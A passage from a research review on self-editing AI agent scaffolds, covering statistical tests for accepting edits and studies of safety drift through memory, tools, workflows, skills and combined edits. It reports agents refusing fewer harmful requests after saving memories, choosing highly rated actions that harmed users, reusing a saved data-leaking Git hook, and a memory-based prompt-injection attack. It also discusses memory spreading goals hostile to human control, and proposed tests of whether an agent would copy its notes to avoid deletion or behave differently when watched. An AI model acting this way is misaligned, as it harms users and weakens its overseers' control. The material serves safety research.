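Nobody knows the true values of these quantities, so the acceptance rule uses estimates (marked with hats) and allows for error. An edit has to pass two tests:

L̂ ≥ τ and D̂ ≤ d,

where D̂ is the measured average change on tasks that worked. The developer must set the threshold τ high enough that

τ − ε_L − (1 − Ẑ + ε_Z)(d + ε_D) > 0,

where each ε is a margin of error. The left-hand side is the gain that the rule guarantees. The chance of accepting an edit whose true gain is smaller than that is at most a level fixed in advance.

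These margins can be very large. Cai and colleagues illustrate the rule with 2,000 stored tasks, 1,000 failed ones, and 20,000 runs per task for each version. With Z = 0.3 and d = 0.05, their formulas give a τ of about 0.225, so an edit would have to fix three quarters of all failures, and testing it would take about 96 million runs. Nobody could use the rule in this form on a working agent, but the formulas assume the worst case, and sharper statistical methods need far fewer runs.

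The rule also has a ceiling. If J is the current success rate and ε the combined measurement error, the rule can approve an improvement only while

J < 1 − (1 − Z)d − ε.

The ceiling exists because the rule deducts the full allowance d from every edit, including one that breaks nothing. With d = 0.05 and perfect measurement, it cannot approve any improvement to an agent that already succeeds on more than about 95% of tasks. A second rule in the paper removes this ceiling by deducting only the losses measured for each edit. Testing still takes more runs as the agent gets better, because the remaining gains are smaller and harder to distinguish from noise.

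A strict rule with few tests rejects many good edits. In an experiment on data-science programming, Cai and colleagues had a model make 288 attempts at an edit and tested the results on 48 tasks at a time. Only two passed, so the check kept bad edits out mainly by rejecting almost everything. On separate tasks, between 26% and 39% of the attempts appeared to meet the target, depending on how the model generated them. One rejected edit had an estimated L of 0.146, well above the required 0.05, but the lower end of its margin was 0.038. Further runs supported an overall gain of at least 5.6 points on the separate tasks.

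### When the tasks change

The basic guarantee assumes that the test tasks resemble the work the agent will do. To allow for distribution shift, Cai and colleagues use η, the largest difference between two mixes of tasks in the probability of any group of tasks. If 5% of the work is of a new kind and the rest keeps its old proportions, η is 0.05. When the work changes over a series of edits, the guaranteed total gain falls by the sum of these shifts. If the test tasks differ from the real ones by η, a comparison between two versions can be wrong by up to 2η, because the mismatch can make the new version look better by up to η and the old one look worse by up to η.

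Test results for a frozen scaffold also become less reliable when its tasks change, because the success rate of an unchanged agent can then move by up to η. A scaffold that scored 85% before release might succeed only 75% of the time once a tenth of the work is different. Freezing prevents losses from bad edits, but the developer still has to keep testing the scaffold on current tasks.

### How many runs a comparison takes

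Suppose two versions of a scaffold both succeed about 70% of the time, and a developer wants to detect a difference of Δ between them. The usual standard is 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, at the 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. If all runs are independent, each version needs about

n = 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

runs. A 2-point gain takes about 8,200 runs per version, and a 10-point gain about 330.

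An agent that handles 100 tasks a day, half with each version, would need 164 days to detect the 2-point gain and about a week to detect the 10-point gain. A vendor with a thousand such agents could collect enough results to detect the smaller gain in four hours, if its customers shared the outcomes. This gives reviewed releases a large advantage over agents that each test their own edits.

Paired tests can reduce the number of runs. Both versions attempt the same tasks, and only the tasks on which they disagree count as evidence. Suppose an edit fixes 6% of tasks and breaks 4%, so the two versions disagree on 10% and the net gain is 2 points. The number of tasks needed is roughly

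0.10 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.02² = 1,960.

That is about 3,900 runs in total, compared with 16,400 without pairing. If the edit fixes 3% and breaks 1%, about 780 tasks are enough. Pairing helps less when an agent's results vary a lot from run to run. In the extreme case, where every task has the same 70% chance of success on every run, the two versions would disagree on about 42% of tasks and pairing would save nothing.

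A deployed agent often can't run paired tests on its real work. To compare two scaffolds, it would have to do each job twice, and it can't place the same order or send the same email twice just for a test.

### Testing one edit after another

An agent that keeps proposing edits will eventually propose a useless one that happens to score well. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) studied this with small models whose prompts changed over many rounds. A common rule is to keep any edit that raises the score on a small, reused set of tasks, and the study used a set of 40. When no large improvement was available, this rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not help on a separate set. The weakest model lost 4.9 points.

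PACE uses a paired test that works like a series of bets, starting with a stake of 1. Whenever the old and new versions disagree on a task, the stake grows by half if the new one is right and shrinks by half if the old one is. PACE accepts the edit if the stake reaches 20. For a useless edit, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often someone checks the stake. In runs with one known good edit among many doubtful ones, PACE accepted only the good one, while 30% to 42% of the edits accepted by the common rule were useless or harmful.

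PACE can miss real improvements. An edit that wins six disagreements for every four it loses is a real improvement, but six wins and four losses multiply the stake by 1.5⁶ × 0.5⁴, or about 0.71, so the stake tends to shrink however many tests are run. Smaller bets would fix this but would take longer to detect large gains. The 5% limit also applies to each edit separately, so an agent that proposes 100 useless edits may accept about five.

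Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined the very small checks that many systems use in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*. In each round, a model proposed eight new versions of its own prompt. To qualify, a version had to gain at least 2 points on 1,500 mathematics problems and lose no more than 2 on 1,500 general-knowledge questions. The small check accepted the first version that beat the current prompt on a few problems and did no worse on a few questions. It accepted a version that did not qualify in 57.8% of replayed runs with 3 tasks, 78.6% with 10 and 77.1% with 30. The larger samples probably did worse because ties, which the check rejects, were less common.

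The paper's own method, BranchCert, compares all eight candidates with a single set of results for the current prompt. It takes the tasks in random order and stops as soon as the evidence is clear. The version that needs fewer runs also uses scores from earlier rounds. It made no wrong decisions and needed 19.4% of the possible scores on average, which is still about 5,200 runs per round on tasks with known answers. No candidate qualified in 41 of the 48 rounds, so a good check has to be able to reject every proposed edit.

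### Editing without correct answers

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TTHE*, tried to check edits without known answers. In their method, Test-Time Harness Evolution, one fixed model does the tasks, proposes the edits and judges the results. They applied it to database questions, where the agent has to write a query that answers a question asked in plain English.

1. The current scaffold attempts a batch of ten questions, and the system saves its answers and a record of each run.
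2. Three proposers each edit their own copy of the scaffold after reading the records. One makes cautious repairs, one explores and one looks for weaknesses.
3. Each edited version attempts the same ten questions. The proposers then edit again, for three rounds in all.
4. A judge reads the code and run records of the three final versions and picks one. It can see whether a query ran and whether the result had a plausible shape, but not whether the answer was right.
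5. The chosen version's saved answers become the final answers for the batch, and that version is the starting point for the next ten questions.

On 50 hard questions, this method averaged 48.7% over three runs, compared with 12.7% for the fixed scaffold. Extra attempts alone did not explain the gain, since the fixed scaffold scored only 16% when it tried each question ten times and took the most common result. Useful edits included looking up the exact spelling of values in the database before writing a query and working out how many columns the answer should have.

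Nie and colleagues picked the questions from those that the fixed scaffold had repeatedly got wrong, so it had a lot of room to improve. It answered only six or seven correctly, so the test shows very little about regressions. A 36-point gain is also unusually easy to detect, requiring about 25 runs per version by the earlier formula. The method also raised the score on the full set of 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 55.1% to 67.8%, which suggests that it can help on a less selective set, at least when it starts from a simple scaffold.

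Most of the gain did not depend on carrying edits forward. In a single run on 50 questions, the method scored 50% when each batch started from the previous batch's scaffold and 44% when every batch started from the original, a difference of three questions.

Nie and colleagues did not compare their method with a scaffold that a developer had searched for in advance using correct answers. The closest comparison is a smaller test in which they edited the scaffold on 30 of the questions, without answers, and then froze it. On 20 questions about other databases, the original scaffold got 2 right, the frozen version got 10, and a version that kept editing got 13. Editing during the new questions may have added three correct answers, but the earlier edits had already added eight.

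### What the judge missed

The model, acting as judge, often failed to pick the best version of the scaffold it had written. In the run that scored 50%, choosing the best of the three final versions for every batch would have scored 64%. Including versions from earlier rounds would have raised this to 70%. In one batch, the judge chose a version with three correct answers when another had four. Some of the errors were queries that ran without trouble but returned extra columns or the wrong level of detail.

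The judge also had no real option to reject all the edits. A working edit replaced its parent before the final choice, so the judge could keep the old scaffold only if every edit on one of the three copies failed to load. This did little harm when the old scaffold got 12% right, but forcing a change every ten tasks would be reckless with an agent that already succeeds 90% of the time.

Nie and colleagues also work out when a repair is worth making. Suppose an edit adds a step that acts only on outputs with some warning sign, such as a query that returns no rows. Let m be the share of outputs with the sign, π the share of those that are actually wrong, r the share of the wrong ones that the step repairs, and u the share of the right ones that it ruins. Let ε be the share of all outputs that lack the sign but change anyway. The edit is sure to help on balance if

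mπr > m(1 − π)u + ε.

For example, suppose 20 outputs have the warning sign and 15 of them are wrong. If the step fixes 40% of the wrong outputs and breaks 60% of the right ones, it fixes six and breaks three. If only ten of the 20 are wrong, the same step fixes four and breaks six. An agent with no correct answers to check against can't determine which case applies.

An edit avoids this problem if the sign appears only on outputs that are certain to be wrong and the edit leaves everything else alone. Such an edit cannot reduce the number of correct answers. A file in a format that the task forbids is such a sign, but an empty query result is not, because sometimes the right answer is that no rows match. Even a safe edit may be useless, because removing the sign doesn't prove that the new output is correct.

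### Stronger checks and their costs

Operators can add other checks, and each works best against a different kind of problem.

| Check | What it can catch | What it costs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay on past tasks | Regressions on familiar work | Many runs, stored environments and known answers | Trouble with new kinds of task |
| Trial copy on current tasks | Trouble with today's tasks and systems | A second run of each task, and someone to grade it | Effects of actions the copy may not take |
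| Human approval | New permissions, cheating, rules that fit only one task | Skilled time and delay | Harm that appears only when the scaffold runs |
| Rollback | Crashes, and declines that someone notices | Failures before anyone notices | Actions that nobody can undo |

Replay is the best way to find regressions, but it gets expensive when tasks are long. Live-SWE-agent with Claude 4.5 Sonnet cost $0.68 per bug. At that rate, running 1,960 tasks on both the old and new versions would cost about $2,700. Reusing saved results from the old version could halve that. Self-Harness's comparison of total passes is cheaper but can miss regressions on individual tasks.

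A trial copy works on current tasks but must not affect anyone. It can write a bug fix that the user never sees, but it can't find out how a customer would have replied to its email. Someone still has to decide which version did better work, and that person's time may cost more than the extra computing.

Human approval is most useful for edits whose danger is visible in the text, such as one that widens the agent's access to files. It is a poor way to judge whether an edit will improve performance. The clean-up prompt in Meta-Harness's search, for example, looked reasonable but lowered the score. Asking people to approve every edit also encourages them to approve without reading.

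Rollback takes little effort and every editable agent should have it, but it works only after someone has noticed a problem. If an edit lowers the success rate by 10 points, detecting the drop would normally take about 330 graded tasks, with about 33 additional failures. Detecting a 2-point drop would take about 8,200 tasks, or nearly three months at 100 tasks a day, with 164 additional failures. Restoring the old scaffold also doesn't recall messages the agent has sent or reverse payments it has made.

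### When a checked edit becomes a release

A runtime edit becomes a reviewed release when it has to wait for approval from a test or person the agent cannot override, while the old version keeps running. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) describes such a system. Each change to a versioned scaffold must pass a statistical test, which produces a record that people can audit and counts against a fixed limit on errors. If the agent cannot alter the test, these changes are small reviewed releases, even though the agent proposes them while it runs. With two strong models, the system's additional mechanisms solved four or five more tasks out of 52, too few to show how reliable the system's decisions are.

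By the same standard, MOSS makes reviewed releases when a user actually decides whether to install them. Exo could do so if its operator added a test on past tasks and kept the agent from changing it. Test-Time Harness Evolution does not, because its judge chooses among edits without first checking whether any of them should replace the current scaffold.

An agent with two hours left on a bug can't wait for 1,960 replays, but it can limit the damage from a bad edit by using the edit for that bug only and checking the finished work instead of the edit. For example, the agent with the forty-minute test suite could change its retry loop to run only the relevant tests after each attempt, then run the full suite once before submitting its fix. If the full suite finds a fault, the agent has lost some time but hasn't submitted a bad fix. Keeping the new loop for every later bug is a bigger decision,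 which the agent can propose for the next release.

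## Does a frozen scaffold keep an agent's behaviour stable?

An edit can pass a test of task success and still make an agent less careful. Suppose the coding agent removes an instruction to ask before deleting files, because waiting for answers slows it down. The next week, it gives its shell tool access to more folders. The week after, it changes its memory rule so that an old warning about a fragile database no longer loads. Each edit saves time and looks minor, but after a month the agent may differ in important ways from the one the developer reviewed for safety.

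Freezing the scaffold prevents drift caused by the agent's edits to it. But a frozen scaffold still gives the model new memories, web pages and files, and any of these can change what the agent does.

### Goals that might change after release

Alignment researchers, who study whether AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have mostly applied the argument about drift to memory. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, points out that a new belief can change how an agent applies its goals even when the wording of those goals stays the same. An agent told to be helpful and honest to people might conclude that some AI systems count as people. If it saves that conclusion, it will apply the instruction very differently from then on. Herd thinks blocking such beliefs would be difficult because they are hard to separate from the useful things an agent learns.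 Reflection might also make an agent's values more coherent, which could be good or bad for safety.

Dangerous goals may also spread through an agent's memory more easily than other goals. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, a 2025 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a long-term goal gives an agent a reason to leave notes that pass the goal on to later runs. Such goals could therefore become common in memory even if they arose rarely. Tests before release might miss the problem, because memory builds up during a long deployment through a longer chain of events than an auditor can feasibly simulate.

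A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* objected that if rewards determine which memories survive, deployment may work much like training. It would then be unclear why deployment should favour long-term goals. One reply was that many deployments run in parallel, so there are more chances for one of them to go wrong.

The 2025 essay calls the risk speculative. A later essay, Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, calls this kind of spread the most plausible near-term way for AI systems to become consistently hostile to human control. It also calls this "still quite unlikely right now", because current models are unreliable and poor at stealth and long-term planning. Of the company reports it compares, only Anthropic's risk report for Claude Mythos discusses the problem for a particular model.

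None of this requires an edit to the scaffold, since an agent that can only write notes can still pass on a belief or a goal. These arguments support controls on memory at least as much as freezing code. Among other remedies, Redwood suggests keeping memory readable, resetting it periodically and monitoring the model with a second copy that doesn't have the memories.

### Memory, tools and workflows

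*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways a self-changing agent can become less safe. In the main experiment on memory, a coding agent running Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through software issues for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. The researchers then put those strategies in its context and asked it for harmful programs. It refused 54.4% of the requests, down from 99.4%, and the share it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

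Memories can also teach an agent to chase good ratings. The researchers wrote 40 cases in which past actions had earned high or low ratings, then gave the agent a new request. Leading models often chose the action that had earned high ratings, even when it harmed the user or the company. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro offered reassurance and breathing exercises to a user who had been shot. No model did anything unsafe without the memories. But the researchers wrote these cases to expose the problem, so the results do not show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

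The tool experiment used 25 pairs of tasks. In the first task of each pair, the agent might write and save a tool, such as one that unpacks archives. In the second, it might use that tool where a security flaw would matter, such as on an archive built to overwrite system files. Across eight models, agents handled the second task unsafely 65.5% of the time on average. About half of these failures came from a flawed tool and half from careless use of a sound one. The main results do not include agents that did the second task without a saved tool, so they do not show how much saving the tool added to the risk.

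Shao and colleagues used AFlow to search for a better workflow for solving programming problems. The winning workflow generated three answers and had the model choose among or combine them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the share fulfilled rose from 54.4% to 83.1%. The selection step could favour the most detailed answer, which was sometimes the most harmful.

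| What changed | Measured result | Would freezing the scaffold have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refusals fell from 99.4% to 54.4% | No, unless the agent also stopped adding memories |
| Tools | Agents handled 65.5% of later tasks unsafely | Partly, if the agent could not save tools |
| Workflow | Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6% | No, because the search could run before release |

The workflow result shows a risk of freezing a scaffold. A reviewer who read that workflow would probably see nothing wrong, and freezing it would give every user the same unsafe behaviour. The developer would need to test how the winning scaffold responds to harmful requests as well as how many problems it solves.

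Simple changes to the prompt helped somewhat. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%. Adding a safety instruction to the workflow's selection step reduced the share of harmful requests fulfilled from 83.1% to 77.5%.

### Harm saved as a useful skill

A more recent study, *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tracked unsafe procedures from the task that produced them to later, harmless tasks. In one example, a user asks an agent for a Git hook, a script that runs automatically when someone uses a code repository. The hook sends local settings files to an outside address, and the user asks the agent to save it as the team's standard. In a new session, someone asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent installs the same leaking hook.

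The study tested 21 combinations of agents and skill-writing methods, all using MiniMax-M2.7 as the model. Each test had 18 learning tasks, half of them malicious, followed by three ordinary tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over between tasks. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, and 15 carried harm into the new session. Because so many of the learning tasks were malicious, the results show that harm can persist but not how often it would for an ordinary user.

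Learning also improved performance on ordinary tasks in 15 of the combinations, so a developer who measured only usefulness might have approved many of them. A frozen scaffold would have the same problem if its memory rule let the agent save skills.

Mao and colleagues then added SafeEvolve, a method in which a model inspects each new skill, removes unsafe steps and tracks what happens when later tasks use it. With the agent OpenClaw, harm in the new session fell from 21.3% to 4.0%, but the agent also became less useful. A variant that tried to preserve the ordinary steps reduced harm by 16.0 points and kept usefulness within 1.3 points of the unprotected agent.

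### Safe edits that are unsafe together

Checking each change separately can miss a danger that arises only when two changes are combined. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a prompt edit that adds Bob to a group allowed to use the agent's bank accounts, and a memory edit that adds a new account. Bob can use the account only if both edits are made, because without the first he has no permission and without the second there is no account for him to use.

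The researchers, a different group from the one behind the earlier Zhang papers, built a test around this idea. They used existing methods to generate changes to memory, prompts, skills and tools for an agent running Qwen3-32B. None of the changes was a deliberate attack. For each pair of changes, they ran the same request on four versions of the agent: the original, one with the first change, one with the second, and one with both. A pair qualified only if the original agent was safe and each change was safe and useful by itself. A qualifying pair counted as a failure if the agent did something unsafe with both changes and the run records linked this to the combination.

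They repeated the test with sets of three changes. Here the original, all three single changes and all three pairs had to be safe.

| Benchmark | Qualifying pairs that failed | Qualifying sets of three that failed |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 (14.0%) | 15 of 138 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 (18.2%) | Too few to test |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 (1.5%) | 3 of 578 (0.5%) |

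These failures are real, but the percentages are weak evidence of how common they are in deployed agents, and Zhang and colleagues do not present them as an estimate of this. The 60 AgentDojo requests were all variants of one banking task, in which a user wanted the agent to calculate a refund. Every AgentDojo pair also included the same new tool, and a different tool could have led to a very different rate.

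Some failures could also be due to chance. An edit that causes an unsafe action in 10% of runs will usually pass a single test by itself, but may then fail when paired with a second edit that had nothing to do with the problem. Inspecting run records should catch some of these cases, but running each test several times would be a better safeguard.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. An agent with 20 memories, 20 prompts or skills and 20 tools has

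3 × 20² + 20³ = 9,200

combinations that draw on two or three of these groups. One more tool adds another 440. The researchers' alternative is a monitor that keeps a map of which items might interact and checks an action only when all the items in one of those interactions are in use. It left two failures on AgentDojo, one on Agent Security Bench and none on Agent-SafetyBench. It checked between 20.1% and 33.6% of actions and added 20 to 33 seconds per task.

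Reviewed releases have an advantage if developers test the finished version as a whole. Self-Harness, for example, merges edits that have passed separately, so the merged version needs its own safety test. Freezing the finished version prevents new combinations of code and prompts, but a new memory can still interact badly with an old tool.

### The same scaffold with different memories

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of memory alone by keeping the model and the agent's framework fixed. The agents collected notes only from harmless tasks, such as finding things on websites or doing household chores in a simulation. The researchers then gave them harmful requests and counted how many the agents carried out.

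In one set of tests, the agents used Agent Workflow Memory with routines they had extracted in advance, which then stayed frozen. All seven models carried out more harmful requests on all three benchmarks, by 1.8 to 14 percentage points. Some of these increases are small, but an increase in all 21 comparisons is strong evidence of a general effect.

Longer prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so the researchers ran a second comparison that replaced the retrieved notes with extra system instructions of the same length. In this comparison, memory kept growing during use. On BrowserART, which tests browser agents, the models carried out the following shares of harmful requests.

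| Model | No memories | With memories | Longer instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes therefore caused most of the change. Zhao and colleagues attribute this change to notes that describe how to finish a task but not when to refuse one. Retrieving more notes at a time made the agents less safe, even though each note was harmless.

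Part of the increase may reflect greater competence instead of less caution, because an agent that fails at a harmful task looks safe until it learns to do the task properly. The researchers examined cases that had changed from safe to unsafe and found that the notes had mainly helped the agent format its output correctly in 18% to 39% of them in the household test and at most 17% on BrowserART.

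Adding memories of refusals reduced the harm, but the agents then completed fewer ordinary tasks. Developers therefore need to test for unnecessary refusals as well as unsafe actions. They can run both tests before release, but unless the memory is frozen too, they have to repeat them as it grows during deployment.

### Changes that come from outside

An agent can also store text that somebody else wrote. *Zombie Agents* describes an attack in which an agent reads a hostile web page during an ordinary task, saves part of it and later treats it as an instruction. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns that routine memory cleaning may merge or delete an old note containing a safety rule, leaving later versions of the agent with no sign that the rule existed.

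Changing the model can invalidate a safety review even if the scaffold stays the same. Shao and colleagues found that models' safety scores fell after the models trained on tasks they had generated themselves. One agent that had avoided phishing sites began to click on them. A vendor's model update is different from self-training and may well make the agent safer, but the developer has to test the new model with the scaffold to find out.

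Changes in the environment can also alter the behaviour of an agent with a frozen scaffold. For example, an agent with permission to read a shared folder gains access to salaries when somebody puts the payroll there. Freezing the scaffold still helps with diagnosis, because if the agent's behaviour changes, the developer can concentrate on the memories, the model and the environment.

### Edits that make an agent safer

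People who favour editing reply that developers can read, log and undo changes to a scaffold, and can protect some parts of it, as Exo does. But restoring an old file may not undo all the effects of a bad edit, because an agent that followed an unsafe skill for a week may have written other skills and notes based on it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 683 papers and found little evidence on whether systems can repair these later skills and notes, or whether the harm returns once the agent starts learning again. Logging where each note and skill came from would make such repairs easier, but developers would still need to test whether the repairs work.

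Automated edits can also improve safety. *SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) kept the model fixed and searched for changes to four parts of a scaffold: the system prompt, a bank of safety rules, a memory of difficult failures and a policy for using tools. After each round, the system traced unsafe runs to one or more of these parts and proposed limited edits. It kept a new version only if it passed a test of both safety and usefulness. The results on Agent-SafetyBench were as follows.

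| Scaffold | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | Unsafe behaviour without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | 34.6% | 38.7% | 42.9% |
| SHE before the search | 8.6% | 33.5% | 25.7% |
| SHE after the search | 5.5% | 47.6% | 19.8% |

Most of the reduction in successful attacks came from SHE's starting scaffold, before any automated edits. The search contributed more to usefulness, raising task completion under attack by 14.1 points. These results cover tasks used in the search, so the separate AgentHarm test is better evidence about new risks. On that test, the search reduced the average harm score from 19.8% to 9.8% and raised refusals of harmful requests from 78.4% to 86.4%.

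Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) use the name *SafeEvolve* for a different method. It edits one part of the scaffold at a time, compares the old and new versions on the same tasks, and stores the information needed to undo the change. With Qwen3.5-4B, successful attacks on AgentDojo fell from 2.37% to 0.79%, while completion of ordinary tasks rose from 59.79% to 61.86%. The method also trains the model, so these results don't show how much the scaffold edits contributed.

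Both methods rely on tests with known safety outcomes, and a developer could run either one before a release. Their results are good evidence for continuing to improve a scaffold's safety, but they don't show that a deployed agent should approve its own safety rules.

### Unsafe actions and changed goals

All these experiments measured actions, such as writing harmful code, misusing a tool or leaking a file. None showed that an agent had acquired a lasting goal of its own or was deceiving its developer. In the tests with hand-written ratings, the unsafe actions disappeared when the researchers removed the memories. In the skill study's reference runs, agents with empty libraries completed the ordinary tasks safely. The simplest explanation is that the agents were following bad advice that people could delete.

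If Herd is right, this distinction may matter less in practice than it seems to. An agent that loads the same notes at the start of every task may behave as though its goals had changed, whether or not it has anything like a goal of its own. In preliminary results from a 2026 post, *towards deployment time misalignment continuation evals*, leading models also sometimes continued harmful behaviour already under way in their context. According to the post, such behaviour has to spread through memory files, shared code or messages, which people could in principle monitor.

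Repeated unsafe actions alone would not show that an agent has a lasting goal. Researchers could test for one by telling the agent that they were about to delete certain notes and seeing whether it copied them elsewhere when this did not help with its task. They could also check whether it behaved differently when it expected people to read its memory. An agent that was merely following bad advice would have no reason to do either.
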